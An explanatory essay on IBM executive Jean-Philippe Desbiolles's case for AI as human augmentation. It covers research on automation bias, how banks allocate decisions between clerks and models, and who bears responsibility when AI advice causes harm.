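# Jean-Philippe Desbiolles on human responsibility and augmentation rather than replacement by AI

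## Who is Jean-Philippe Desbiolles, and what does he mean by augmented intelligence?

Jean-Philippe Desbiolles is a French executive at IBM. He has spent much of his career selling artificial intelligence to banks and insurers and getting it to work there, and he has written two books on AI for general readers. He holds that AI should strengthen human judgment, and that its effects depend on the people who train it, supervise it and use it. He likes to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that extends what a person can know or decide.

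Augmentation means using AI to help a person who still does the job or makes the decision. Replacement means using AI to take over a task or job that a person did. A bank that gives its advisers a better search tool augments them. A bank that lets software answer customers' emails unaided has replaced people at that task, even if nobody loses a job. So the claim "AI will not replace you" can be true of a job even when AI takes over half the tasks in it.

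### Career

Desbiolles took a master's degree in marketing and finance at KEDGE, a French business school, and began his career in consulting. IBM later posted him to Singapore, where he was lead partner for business analytics, according to Investment Asia's contributor note *Jean Philippe Desbiolles*. He ran the Singapore operations of Watson, IBM's best-known AI system, for three years, according to a biography in Annales des Mines (2019), a French journal on industry. He then spent more than two years in New York, in charge of banking worldwide at the Watson Group, the division that sold the system.

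About 2016 he came back to France to build a team for what IBM called cognitive transformation. The biography puts that team at more than 800 people and names Crédit Mutuel, Orange Bank, the insurer Generali and the telecoms firm Bouygues among its clients. It also credits him with a part in writing the economy ministry's report on a French AI strategy. (Contributors usually supply such biographies themselves, so the headcount is best read as his own or IBM's.)

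In February 2024, Desbiolles spoke on generative AI in banking at a trade event in Cannes. The World AI Cannes Festival's speaker page, *Jean-Philippe DESBIOLLES*, listed him as IBM's managing director and vice president for financial services. KEDGE Alumni's profile *Jean philippe desbiolles*, from about the spring of that year, describes him as head of the Crédit Mutuel account at IBM France and newly appointed vice president for AI business development in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. No later position has been found, nor any public statement by him from 2025 or 2026.

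The Paris publisher Dunod published both books, the first in August 2019 and the second, *Human or AI? Who Will Decide the Future?*, in March 2023. Desbiolles wrote the second with Grégoire Colombet. It describes an experiment and a way to divide decisions among machines, people, and the two together.

### What he told Quebec's financial advisers

An early account of his position comes from a talk he gave at a meeting of the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator. Insurance Portal, a Canadian trade news site, reported that he spoke "last November" but didn't give the year. It must have been 2014 or 2015, because Desbiolles was then a global partner at the Watson Group, which IBM set up in January 2014, and he left New York about 2016.

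Watson was then famous for beating two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings, in February 2011. It played without an internet connection. For each clue, it generated several possible answers from a large store of text, scored each by how well the evidence supported it, and weighed the risk of answering against the possible gain, all in about three seconds. IBM called this kind of software a cognitive system, meaning that it learns from data and from its users, and gives answers with probabilities and evidence attached.

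Desbiolles presented the same system to the advisers as a colleague in training. According to Insurance Portal, Watson learns from what users teach it, what it infers from past interactions, and new information. Account managers continually mark its answers right or wrong. He compared the system to a child whose upbringing depends on its teachers. He also told the advisers that "Watson knows what he knows, but also what he does not know", which describes a confidence score. The score helps only if it is accurate. If the system is wrong half the time when it reports 90% confidence, the adviser is worse off than with no score at all. The report of the talk gives no figures on the score's accuracy.

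His opening example was poor. He told the audience that Garry Kasparov's early wins against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had taught it how to beat him, and that this is machine learning. But Deep Blue won its 1997 match mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it had improved since losing the year before mostly because IBM's engineers reworked it with help from grandmasters. The mistake doesn't damage his case about Watson, which did adjust to feedback, but it overstates how much Deep Blue learned.

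The advisers worried that if they taught the system what they knew, it might soon advise their clients without them. Desbiolles himself had just said that his banking clients were "teaching Watson how to do the work of bankers". He answers this worry in two parts.

Desbiolles split professional competence into knowledge, know-how, and knowing how to conduct oneself, and said Watson could acquire the first two but not the third. People also differ in the risks they are willing to take, and no amount of evidence can settle that for them. He said Watson can present the evidence, but the decision stays with the adviser and the client.

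The point about risk is a good one. Whether a couple near retirement should accept a one-in-ten chance of losing a fifth of their savings depends partly on what they can live with, which isn't in the data. But this is a much better reason to keep the client involved in the decision than to keep the adviser. Once clients have said how much risk they will bear, software could in principle do the rest. In the site's paraphrase, Desbiolles expected such systems to give consumers a lot more power and advisers more power "potentially", which sounds about right. The assurance that the machine at no time replaces the adviser is also the reporter's wording, though it seems a fair summary of the message he wanted to give his audience.

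In March 2016 FO Crédit Mutuel (2016), a trade union branch at a French bank that was a Watson customer, described the system less modestly in a leaflet for staff. The union listed the same abilities, saying that Watson understands ordinary language, generates hypotheses and rates its confidence in each, but added that it could act as adviser or as decision-maker. On that reading, the bank chooses when it sets up the system whether to reserve the decision for a person, because nothing in the software does so.

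### The argument of the 2019 article

Desbiolles (2019) made the general case at more length in *Finance and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. He wrote the paper in French for a special issue of *Réalités industrielles*, an Annales des Mines series, and the French economy and finance ministries had it translated.

He starts from the idea of a general purpose technology, one that ends up changing every trade, as steam and electricity did. AI is one, he argues, and it differs from earlier waves of machinery because it affects work that depends on knowledge and expertise. People in finance thought they were safe and are now directly exposed. This is hardly reassuring, and it fits poorly with what he had told the Quebec advisers. He would call the whole change a "human revolution" for a separate reason, which is that it affects what characterises people, by which he means their senses.

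Desbiolles defines AI as the shift from programming to learning, and so from a deterministic world to a probabilistic one. In a programmed system, somebody writes the rule (refuse the loan if debts exceed a third of income), and the same input always gives the same output for a reason anyone can look up. A learning system estimates the rule from examples, and its output is a likelihood. The examples, and the people who choose and correct them, therefore shape the result. This inference is sound, and most of what he says about human responsibility depends on it.

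Desbiolles then says, in the French text, that one should no longer speak of "so-called artificial" intelligence but of augmented, or even cognitive, intelligence. (The ministries' translators wrote "enhanced" and called it the new buzzword, which turns his recommendation into a remark about fashion.) His reasoning is thinner than one would expect. He says people have reduced AI to mathematics and algorithms, when it now covers language, voice, vision, empathy, reasoning and knowledge management, and needs linguists and psychologists as well as programmers. That may be so, but it is an argument about which disciplines belong in the field, and a system could draw on all of them and still take the decision away from people.

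Desbiolles gives the argument that does support the word a page later, under the heading of augmenting human capital. He writes that cognitive systems give the answer that seems most accurate and the facts behind it, so that people can use their critical sense and free will to decide what makes most sense. He says these systems can also use unstructured data such as video, sound and handwritten documents, which older software did not use and which he estimates make up 80% of all data. A bank's chief investment officer could load all the firm's research into one of these systems, and every adviser would then work from it. Instead of pushing products at customers, advisers could explain why one product suits a particular person better than another.

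Evidence can therefore keep the person in charge only if it is what actually produced the recommendation and the person has the time and skill to examine it. The article gives a reason to doubt the second condition. Desbiolles reports that in risk and compliance work, an AI system can process a two-hundred-page file in a few minutes, while an employee needs several hours. The bank pays for the system to save those hours, but the employee would have used them to learn enough to notice a mistake. If she rereads the whole file, she keeps her critical judgment but the bank loses its saving. If she reads only the extract that the system selected, the system has chosen what she bases her judgment on. Desbiolles doesn't discuss this trade-off.

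Some of what the article describes is not augmentation by the definition above. One section announces the death of automated processes and the arrival of "learning processes", which are business procedures that use machine learning to improve from their own results. When such a procedure runs from start to finish, no employee weighs the evidence in each case.

Desbiolles also later changed his view of what stays human. In Quebec he had said that Watson could not take on the third kind of competence, knowing how to conduct oneself. In 2019 he lists this competence, which he describes as emotion and personality, among the things that pass between people and machines in the new collaboration. He grants that software is still rudimentary at handling feelings, and he still ranks people well ahead in empathy.

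The article ends with the sentence that became Desbiolles's motto: AI will be what we make of it. He supports it with two practical lessons. First, AI is "anything but magic", because supervising its learning and getting people to adopt it takes a lot of work. Second, the more people use an AI, the better it becomes. This depends on the first lesson, because use improves a system only when somebody corrects its errors and feeds the corrections back, so advisers who click "accept" without reading teach it nothing useful.

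Desbiolles adds an exception to his motto when he writes that nothing is inevitable except that AI will be everywhere. In his view, a bank may decide how to train and supervise its system, but not whether to have one. He presents the philosophical and ethical fears he mentions as obstacles for "change management" to remove. Someone who thinks that certain decisions should stay free of AI would say that choosing where not to use it is also part of what we make of it.

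### The first book

Desbiolles used a slightly altered version of the motto as the title of his 2019 book, *L'IA sera ce que tu en feras*, a 145-page work subtitled "the 10 golden rules of artificial intelligence". The title replaces the article's "we" with *tu*, the familiar French "you", and so addresses a single reader. The publisher's summary, which opens in his voice, says he is tired of hearing that AI is all-powerful and that it is stupid, and tired of people who theorise when they could be doing, or who think about data and forget about learning. He says they treat AI as a technological subject when it is a human one.

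The summary then says that the rules are ours to set because we create, train and supervise these systems and are their final beneficiaries. In a bank, these roles rarely belong to the same people, which the word "we" obscures and *tu* obscures even more. IBM's engineers build the system, the advisers train it, a manager supervises it, and the customer is supposed to benefit. A customer who gets bad advice has played no part in building, training or supervising the system.

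### IBM's principle, and where the idea comes from

Desbiolles's position is very close to that of his employer, IBM. The first of IBM's published principles on trust in AI, which its chief executive announced in January 2017, is that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) states that the company designs all its AI systems to augment people, not replace them. The paper traces this idea to Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's second president, who wanted the company's machines to be "tools for extending the powers of the human beings who use them".

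IBM's French staff took the same message to other professions. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Watson n'enterrera pas le médecin*, Pascal Gené, then responsible for Watson, assured doctors that the technology would not make them disappear and that they would go on making decisions with their patients. Desbiolles made the same argument about advisers in his Quebec talk. Asked about replacement in MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Artificial intelligence elementary IBM Watson*, Pascal Sempé, a sales consultant for Watson's health products, called the idea "a sacrilege". It is impossible to tell from outside how much of the position Desbiolles worked out for himself. He was giving this talk before IBM announced the principle, but he already worked for IBM.

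IBM was in some ways more guarded in 2023 than Desbiolles had been in the 2019 article. He had declared that the means now existed to identify and correct an AI system's biases in real time, and cited an IBM product. In 2023 the company conceded that industry was slow to adopt tools for testing fairness and that more work was needed. It also described an effect it named "shift-right intelligence-augmentation", in which AI that augments one employee can make a colleague's tasks obsolete. A promise to use AI only for augmentation then becomes hard to keep, because the same system augments one person and replaces another.

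Desbiolles has a commercial interest in what he says about AI. FO Crédit Mutuel put the bank's spending on Watson at more than twenty million euros, and he worked on that project and later ran the account. The 2019 article supports his claims with an IBM survey and several IBM products. Advisers who fear for their jobs are bad at training the system that depends on them, so a seller has every reason to tell them they are safe, whether or not they are. Even the warning that AI is not magic and takes considerable work suits a company that charges for the work. His word alone is therefore weak evidence for his reassurances, but they may still be true, and the claims about learning and evidence can be tested without trusting him. IBM now sells its AI under the name watsonx, as The AI Summit's *IBM's decade of AI* (2025) recounts.

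The idea is much older than its use in marketing. IBM credits it to J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and Douglas Engelbart, whose Augmentation Research Center produced the computer mouse. Licklider tracked his own working day and found that about 85% of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and calculating. He wanted the computer to do that part, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. In a 1962 report, Engelbart set out to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Both men's ideas are recognisable in Desbiolles's adviser, who has the evidence laid out for her but still makes the choice.

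Licklider, however, saw the partnership between people and computers as temporary, a qualification that the later corporate versions leave out. He was willing to concede that machines might one day outdo people at all thinking. Until then, he thought, there would be a period of augmentation in which each did something the other could not, and it might last ten years or five hundred. Desbiolles and IBM instead present augmentation as the purpose of AI.

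## When should a person decide, when the machine, and when both?

By June 2022 Desbiolles no longer made the promise he had made in Quebec, that a person would make every decision. In *AI@SCALE requires trust and adoption* (2022), an article for the French bank Societe Generale, he complained that people think about AI in a binary way. Some always want humans at the centre of everything, and others want machines to take over because they now outdo us in many respects. He asked companies to accept that AI will have priority in some cases, that "in others the Human will have to decide alone", and that in the rest the two must collaborate.

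When AI decides alone, it replaces the person, so only the shared decisions count as augmentation. The Quebec assurance might still hold for advice on savings if Desbiolles would always make that a shared decision. But he doesn't say whether he would, and he gives no examples of which decisions belong in which category.

Desbiolles wants companies to use evidence, rather than enthusiasm or fear, to decide why, when and how to use a person or a machine. This position is better than the earlier one because someone can measure who decides best and find out that he is wrong.

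His argument about trust is weak. He calls adoption the main obstacle to AI in business and writes that the approach works only if people trust the system's results. But trust helps only when the system is right, and some of IBM's own clients have had trouble with employees who trusted it too much.

### The Titanic experiment

Desbiolles and Colombet's *Humain ou IA ?* (2023) tries to supply some of the evidence. According to the publisher's summary, it presents an experiment with 150 people and an AI, designed to show how people decide when an algorithm gives them a recommendation. The experiment opens by asking whether William T., a 39-year-old travelling alone in second class on the Titanic, survived. The publisher reports the lesson that combining people and AI is better than setting them against each other, but gives no scores.

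Researchers at IBM France ran a study that looks very similar. Colombet, the book's co-author, headed an IBM product called AI Decision Coordination. In the podcast notes for *IBM's Breakthrough in AI-Human Collaboration*, Kaleky (2023) traces the product to work Colombet did before the pandemic with a colleague named Thomas. The product's chief technology officer was Thomas Baudel. The book therefore probably draws on Baudel's research, but neither he nor the publisher says the two experiments are the same, so his figures can't be used in place of those missing from the book.

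Baudel (2023) also begins with the Titanic in *In-the-loop / on-the-loop*, a talk for people in finance. He maps the passengers by sex, class and whether they survived. Most women in first and second class survived, and most men in second and third class died, so anyone who has seen the map will guess that William T. died. The fates of first-class men were mixed, so for them it is reasonable to follow an algorithm that may have used more information. It is harder to know what to do when the algorithm marks a third-class man as a survivor, because the prediction may reflect something the person missed or may be a mistake.

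Baudel and four colleagues measured what people do with such advice in an online study, *Addressing Cognitive Biases in Augmented Business Decision Systems* (2020). People deciding alone were right 72% of the time, the algorithm alone 75%, and people who had its recommendation 76%. Adding a person therefore improved on the algorithm by only one percentage point, and a company would have to pay someone to make every decision to gain that point.

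The average also includes cases where the recommendation was wrong. In those cases, which a human check is supposed to catch, having the recommendation made people's decisions 5% worse. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

The case for pairing people with an algorithm was weaker when the algorithm was more accurate. In *ObjectivAIze*, Baudel (2021) reports that when the algorithm was right 80% of the time, the pair scored about 98% of what the algorithm scored alone, or about 78% right. That was better than the 72% people managed unaided, but worse than using the algorithm alone. From this experiment and other people's, Baudel concluded that advice from an algorithm below about 70% accuracy does harm, that human intervention does harm in some tasks when the algorithm is above 80%, and that working together helps only in the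 narrow range between.

Those thresholds come from particular tasks and shouldn't be carried over to other work. A specialist who is right 95% of the time could presumably improve on an algorithm that is right 85% of the time. The Titanic is also an odd test of what people add, because nobody can telephone William T. for more information. Baudel lists the use of context and the search for outside information among people's strengths, and a bank clerk who rings a customer about a strange payment uses both.

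### How IBM allocates decisions

AI Decision Coordination turns this research into a way of running a department. A company uses it to set a decision allocation, a rule that sends each case to the machine alone, a person alone, or both. The algorithm gives each case a confidence score. For each level of confidence, the company measures the accuracy of the machine, of a person, and of a person with the machine's advice. It then adds in the costs and picks the cheapest or most accurate arrangement for that level.

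The accuracy of the pair is the hardest of these to measure. If employees ask for advice mainly on difficult cases, the pair will look less accurate than it is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes a cleaner comparison, in which randomly selected cases come with a recommendation and a person makes the final decision in every case.

Accuracy alone would also be a terrible guide in fraud work. If one alert in a thousand is a real fraud, a machine that dismisses every alert is right 99.9% of the time and catches nothing. The company therefore has to put a price on mistakes, and on its employees' time:

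expected cost per case = error rate × cost of an error + cost of the person's time

In an example with invented numbers, a bank sorts payment alerts into three groups by a model's fraud score. Every error, whether a missed fraud or a false alarm, costs €200, and a clerk's time costs €10 per alert. The model's running cost is small enough to ignore.

| Fraud score (invented figures) | Machine alone | Clerk alone | Clerk with machine |
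| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1% wrong, €2 | 4% wrong, €18 | 0.5% wrong, €11 |
| Middle | 40% wrong, €80 | 15% wrong, €40 | 20% wrong, €50 |
| High | 20% wrong, €40 | 20% wrong, €50 | 10% wrong, €30 |

The bank would let the machine decide the cases with low scores, a clerk decide those with middle scores, and the two together decide those with high scores. The clerk wouldn't see the machine's advice on the middle scores, because the advice is bad in that range and would mislead her. This arrangement uses all three of Desbiolles's categories, and nobody had to decide in advance whether humans belong at the centre.

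At low scores, however, the bank leaves the clerk out even though she and the machine together make half as many mistakes as the machine alone, because the errors she would prevent are worth less than her time. If an error cost more than €2,000 instead of €200, the bank would include her. Whether a person looks at the case therefore depends on the cost the bank assigns to an error.

IBM discusses this problem in lending. When a model wrongly marks an applicant as a bad risk, the lender loses little and the applicant may lose a great deal, yet the lender chooses the threshold. Researchers on a project at IBM Research are looking for ways to reconsider such thresholds that take both sides' losses into account. If only the lender's losses count, an allocation rule that is optimal for the bank can be bad for its customers.

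Cases that the machine closes alone create a second problem. If nobody reviews a dismissed alert, the bank may never learn that it was a fraud, and the machine's error rate will look lower than it is. The bank can address this by having people review a random sample of dismissed alerts, though this reduces the saving slightly.

### Two cases from banks

IBM describes a European bank that installed AI models to reduce false alerts about fraudulent transfers. False alerts fell considerably, but the clerks still felt overwhelmed and still missed significant amounts of fraud. IBM concedes that the AI had not augmented anyone's intelligence, since the clerks had become no better at finding fraud.

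The bank then used AI Decision Coordination to compare the models with what its clerks did. Only 0.1% of the alerts were relevant, and the clerks had very little chance of spotting them. Under IBM's analysis, the models would make some decisions alone. For others, a clerk would phone the client to check whether the alert was serious. Alerts with a very high predicted likelihood of fraud could go to both the clerks and a specialist team. The case is good evidence that the original arrangement failed, but IBM gives no figures on how much more fraud the bank caught afterwards, so the evidence that the new one worked is weak.

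Leaving some decisions to AI is also hard to reconcile with IBM's promise only to augment people. IBM answers that doing so may, paradoxically, augment human performance, because people can spend their time where they are useful. That may well be true of the department as a whole. But by this reasoning, a bank could give nine-tenths of a clerk's cases to AI and still say it had augmented her, which makes it hard to say what would count as replacement.

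The other case concerns money laundering. Banks set their alert systems very cautiously, and IBM says that up to 95–99% of the alerts are irrelevant. The investment-banking arm of a leading European bank used AI to remove 30% of the irrelevant alerts without taking on more risk. The AI also sorted the remaining alerts by type of risk, so that analysts could deal with the most pressing ones earlier.

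At first the analysts reviewed the AI's assessments carefully. After a few months they were following them without considering the cases at all, although some of the alerts still pointed to real risks. This is the more worrying of the two stories, because the bank had done roughly what Desbiolles recommends by keeping skilled people in charge and giving them useful evidence. The problem took months to develop, so a short online experiment could not have detected it.

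Baudel's figures for this kind of work may explain why it happens. In his example, 1.5 million transactions a day set off 50,000 alerts. A first group of employees looks at each alert for 16 seconds and discards about nine in ten. The remaining 5,000 get some 20 minutes each, and three or four turn out to be actual frauds. A model can handle 36% of the alerts in place of the first group, discarding 30% and sending 6% straight to the longer review. The rest still get 16 seconds each, which is hardly enough to read an alert, let alone form an independent view and compare it with the machine's output.

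### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations did worse in tasks that required a decision and better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two improved results when people were better alone, but worsened them when the AI was.

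A seller may be right that a bank's employees will decide better with AI than without it, but the bank may still get the best decisions from the AI alone or, in other cases, from the employees alone. The general lesson that the publisher draws from the 2023 book is therefore too strong for decisions, which are the book's subject. The division Desbiolles proposed in 2022 holds up rather well.

More recent work focuses less on the average and more on how people use advice. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane (2025) reports a field experiment on screening innovations that tracked the screeners' mouse movements. Screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to reject an entry on objective criteria overruled them more often, especially when the AI supplied a narrative. Lane interprets this as greater scrutiny. But screeners who already disagreed may have looked harder for reasons,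 and an override is not necessarily correct. Still, the result differs from that of the analysts at the bank and suggests that blind agreement isn't inevitable.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) looked at four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. They found that clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but argue that agreement is a poor measure of influence. A doctor who agrees with the machine may have reached the same answer unaided, or may have given up a better one. Similarly, a bank manager who sees analysts agree with a model four times out of five can't tell from that figure whether anyone is checking. The researchers also found the opposite of deferring to the AI, with people anchored to their own earlier judgment.

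Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that earlier reviews of automation bias dealt with traditional computer aids and that work on modern AI in the workplace is still limited. The experiments Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled are also old by the field's standards. Their results and Baudel's both imply that, as AI gets more accurate, there will be more decisions where involving a person will make the outcome worse, unless that person knows something the machine doesn't.

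Olivier Sibony, a French specialist in decision-making, accepts that conclusion. Berbon (2026) reports in *Décider à l'ère de l'IA* that Sibony thinks some models already decide better than people, that this will become more common, and that people will need to know when to delegate and when to stay in command. His view is close to what Desbiolles wrote four years earlier, but Sibony would leave more of the decisions to AI.

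### Why a human check fails, and what helps

Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, reviewed the research on this question for the CNIL, France's data protection authority. In one experiment she describes, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Some clinicians received a machine's recommendation with a short justification, and others did not. The two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the machine alone. When the machine was wrong, the clinicians who had its advice did worse than those who had none. The short justification evidently did not give them enough to catch the error.

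Barot describes another experiment, in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but their diagnoses got better or worse with the quality of the advice, whatever the label. Excessive respect for computers therefore seems an unlikely reason for their reliance on the advice. They may instead have lacked the chance to form their own view before receiving it.

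People can also trust a machine too little. In forecasting experiments, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even when those had up to twice the error rate. So telling employees to be more sceptical does not solve the problem. In the psychiatric study, clinicians who knew such systems better followed the advice less often whether it was right or wrong, when they needed to be sceptical only of the wrong recommendations.

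Barot notes that people with very little time stay close to the machine's suggestion, and that employees take a personal risk by departing from it if their organisation holds the algorithm responsible for the decision. A clerk who misses a fraud, for example, has an excuse only if they followed the model.

Desbiolles's safeguard is to have the system present its evidence along with its answer. Barot (2024) describes a study that gives reason for caution in the French version of her review, *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides*. Researchers tested a model on clinical cases with medical images, and its final diagnoses were sometimes more accurate than doctors'. But it often misread the images and gave faulty reasoning for a correct diagnosis, so a doctor who carefully checked the reasoning might have rejected the right answer.

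The best reply to all this is that a company can change how it presents the machine's advice instead of exhorting its employees. Baudel's team tried several ways of presenting the same advice. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 76.2% to 76.6% in the versions for which he gives figures, but *ObjectivAIze* reports that people resisted wrong recommendations better when they could choose whether to see the advice. That is a useful gain, and a bank could try offering this choice at very little cost.

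Barot favours having the person form an opinion before seeing the machine's. In one arrangement, the machine then offers its answer as an alternative. This will help most where the person was unsure, because people who have made up their minds dislike changing them. In another, person and machine decide independently and a third party, who has to be paid, settles their disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from which.

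Training can also help. Barot cites an experiment in which users practised on selected examples of a model's behaviour, including some where it was confident and wrong, and became better at judging when to hand it a question. Such training is much closer to what a bank needs than the general appeal for trust in the 2022 article.

Allocation goes further, because an employee can't defer to a machine on a case she decides without its advice. Barot discusses a similar design, in which an algorithm sends each case to a person or to the machine. She says this avoids the biases of trust but leaves the choice of who decides to another automated system. She doubts that this satisfies European law unless the organisation adds human checks. Those checks would be open to the same failings.

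The money-laundering case shows that an allocation rule is not enough by itself, because what people add to the machine's work can change over time. If the bank had measured its analysts in the first month, it would have found that they were careful and improved on the model, and it would have assigned them cases on that basis. A few months later the same analysts were adding nothing. To find that out, the bank would have to keep testing them, for instance by mixing in old alerts where it already knew the outcome and the model's recommendation was wrong.

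## Who is responsible when an AI system's advice causes harm?

Tests like these would show the bank that its analysts had stopped checking, but not who should answer for a laundered payment that got through. It might be the analysts, the managers who organised their work, or the company that built the model. Whoever should answer for an outcome is responsible for it, but liability, the legal duty to pay for it or take a penalty, can fall on somebody else.

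Desbiolles has no worked-out theory of who is responsible when an AI system's advice causes harm, but taken together, his remarks over the years form a view. He compared Watson to a child and warned, in Insurance Portal's paraphrase, that a poor education leads to bad behaviour, so the adviser who trains the system must teach it well. According to the publisher's summary of the 2019 book, teaching AI well is the job of people in general.

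Desbiolles doesn't discuss blame in these remarks. We can only infer that those who taught a system badly should answer for what it then does, though it's hard to see what else the comparison with a child could imply.

The comparison with parenting is less helpful than it looks. Parents gradually stop answering for a child as the child learns to answer for himself. A bank's software never becomes able to answer for itself, so the people who teach it would have to stay responsible for as long as anyone used it. Far more people also shape the software than raise a child, including the vendor, the bank and many advisers. The Quebec version places the duty to educate on the individual adviser, who probably has less influence over the result than anyone else involved.

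By 2022 Desbiolles was placing more responsibility on firms. In his article for Societe Generale, he wrote that even with the best tools and standards, "we will - by design - continue to create biases" unless a diverse group of people trains AI. This was a retreat from his 2019 claim that the means now existed to correct bias in real time.

He may well be right that a more varied team would notice more problems, but he gives no evidence, and much bias has nothing to do with who is on the team. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on thirty years of its own decisions, and its managers used to refuse single mothers. However diverse the team, the model will refuse them too unless somebody compares the refusal rates.

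Desbiolles's remedy is to organise the whole company around governance, engineering, and culture and design, within an ethical framework that includes a "sense of accountability". Each company would define what ethics means in its own case. But a customer who has lost money wants the bank judged by a standard it didn't write. He himself cites an IBM study in which fewer than 20% of executives strongly agreed that their actions on AI ethics lived up to their stated principles.

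The talk, the two articles and the book's summary do not divide responsibility among the vendor, the firm and the employee. Patrice Cailleba, a French professor of management, comes closer in *La responsabilité au cœur de l'IA* (2021). He distinguishes the designer, who alone can know the algorithm, from the firm that supplies the technology and the user who feeds it data. He fears that each will accept only a small part of the responsibility and blame the others, or that the public will pick a scapegoat.

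### A bad recommendation at a bank

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for harm only if she had control over the action that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. The American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) applies these two conditions to automated decisions.

In an invented case, a 62-year-old client has €60,000 in savings and tells her adviser that she will need it in two years to repay a loan. The bank's AI system recommends a share fund with 92% confidence. The adviser accepts the recommendation, the market falls by a quarter, and the client ends up €15,000 short. It then emerges that the bank had removed the question about dates from its form to shorten meetings, and that the vendor's model defaults to a ten-year investment when no date is entered.

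| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | The client needed the money in two years | The recommendation, before the client signed |
| Bank | The form had no date, and advisers accepted 97% of recommendations | The form, the length of meetings, the testing |
| Vendor | The model assumed ten years when it had no date | The assumption, or a warning on the screen |

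The adviser had the one fact that mattered and the last chance to use it, so she can't blame the system entirely. But she didn't know the system assumed ten years, and she naturally took the 92% to be about this client. The vendor knew about the assumption but nothing about the client. The bank looks like the most responsible of the three because it could have known nearly everything. It had dropped the question itself, and it could have tested the system on twenty old files of clients who needed their money soon.

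Small changes to the story would shift responsibility. If the vendor had warned the bank in writing about missing dates, most of the vendor's responsibility would pass to the bank. If the adviser had typed in the date and the software had lost it, she would be responsible for little more than failing to notice that a share fund is a strange choice for a two-year investment.

Responsibility also doesn't divide the way compensation does. Compensation has to add up to €15,000, so one party pays less when another pays more, but the bank's failure to test doesn't make the adviser's silence any more excusable. People who accept only a small share of responsibility because others were involved are mistakenly treating blame as a fixed sum.

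### Can anyone control a system that keeps learning?

The bank case is fairly easy because somebody could have found the fault. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that finding the fault will often be impossible with learning machines. Normally, a machine's manual describes how it will behave, and the operator takes on both control and responsibility. For example, a candle's owner is to blame if it burns down the house in ordinary use, but the maker is to blame if it explodes.

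A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since delivery. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

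Desbiolles starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. He told the Quebec advisers that Watson is not programmed and never finishes learning. He infers from this that its teachers matter a great deal, while Matthias infers that its makers and operators have lost control. Both inferences can be true, which is a problem for Desbiolles, because a teacher may have a lot of influence over a system and still be unable to foresee what it will do.

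Putting a person in charge of each decision doesn't obviously help either. Matthias considers software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis.

However, a firm can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A brewery knows that some bottles will burst, though not which ones, and it can test the glass, warn customers and set money aside. A bank can likewise measure how often a system gives unsuitable advice, limit the cases the system handles and switch it off. Responsibility for a risk never depended on a guarantee against errors, although Matthias is right to object that a statistic about most lifts doesn't provide one. He also accepts that a maker might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

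This reply does not cover every case. Even if everyone has tested, warned and supervised sensibly, the system may do something nobody had reason to expect. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the law can still require someone to compensate the people harmed. Matthias's paper makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is because it mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

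### The nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people tend to fill such a gap by blaming whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology.

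One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the correct response.

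French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the pilots' responses among the causes. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

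The adviser in the bank case is in a similar position. The client's file shows that she clicked "accept", while the decision to drop the question about dates is in the minutes of a meeting that no client will read. Desbiolles meant to comfort advisers by assuring them that they and their clients make the decision, but the bank can also use that assurance to blame the adviser.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

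Her argument also doesn't excuse an adviser who had the time and knowledge to object but didn't. It gives the bank a reason to record what the system showed the adviser, how long they had to respond, and whether they could overrule it without a penalty, and to read those records before disciplining anyone.

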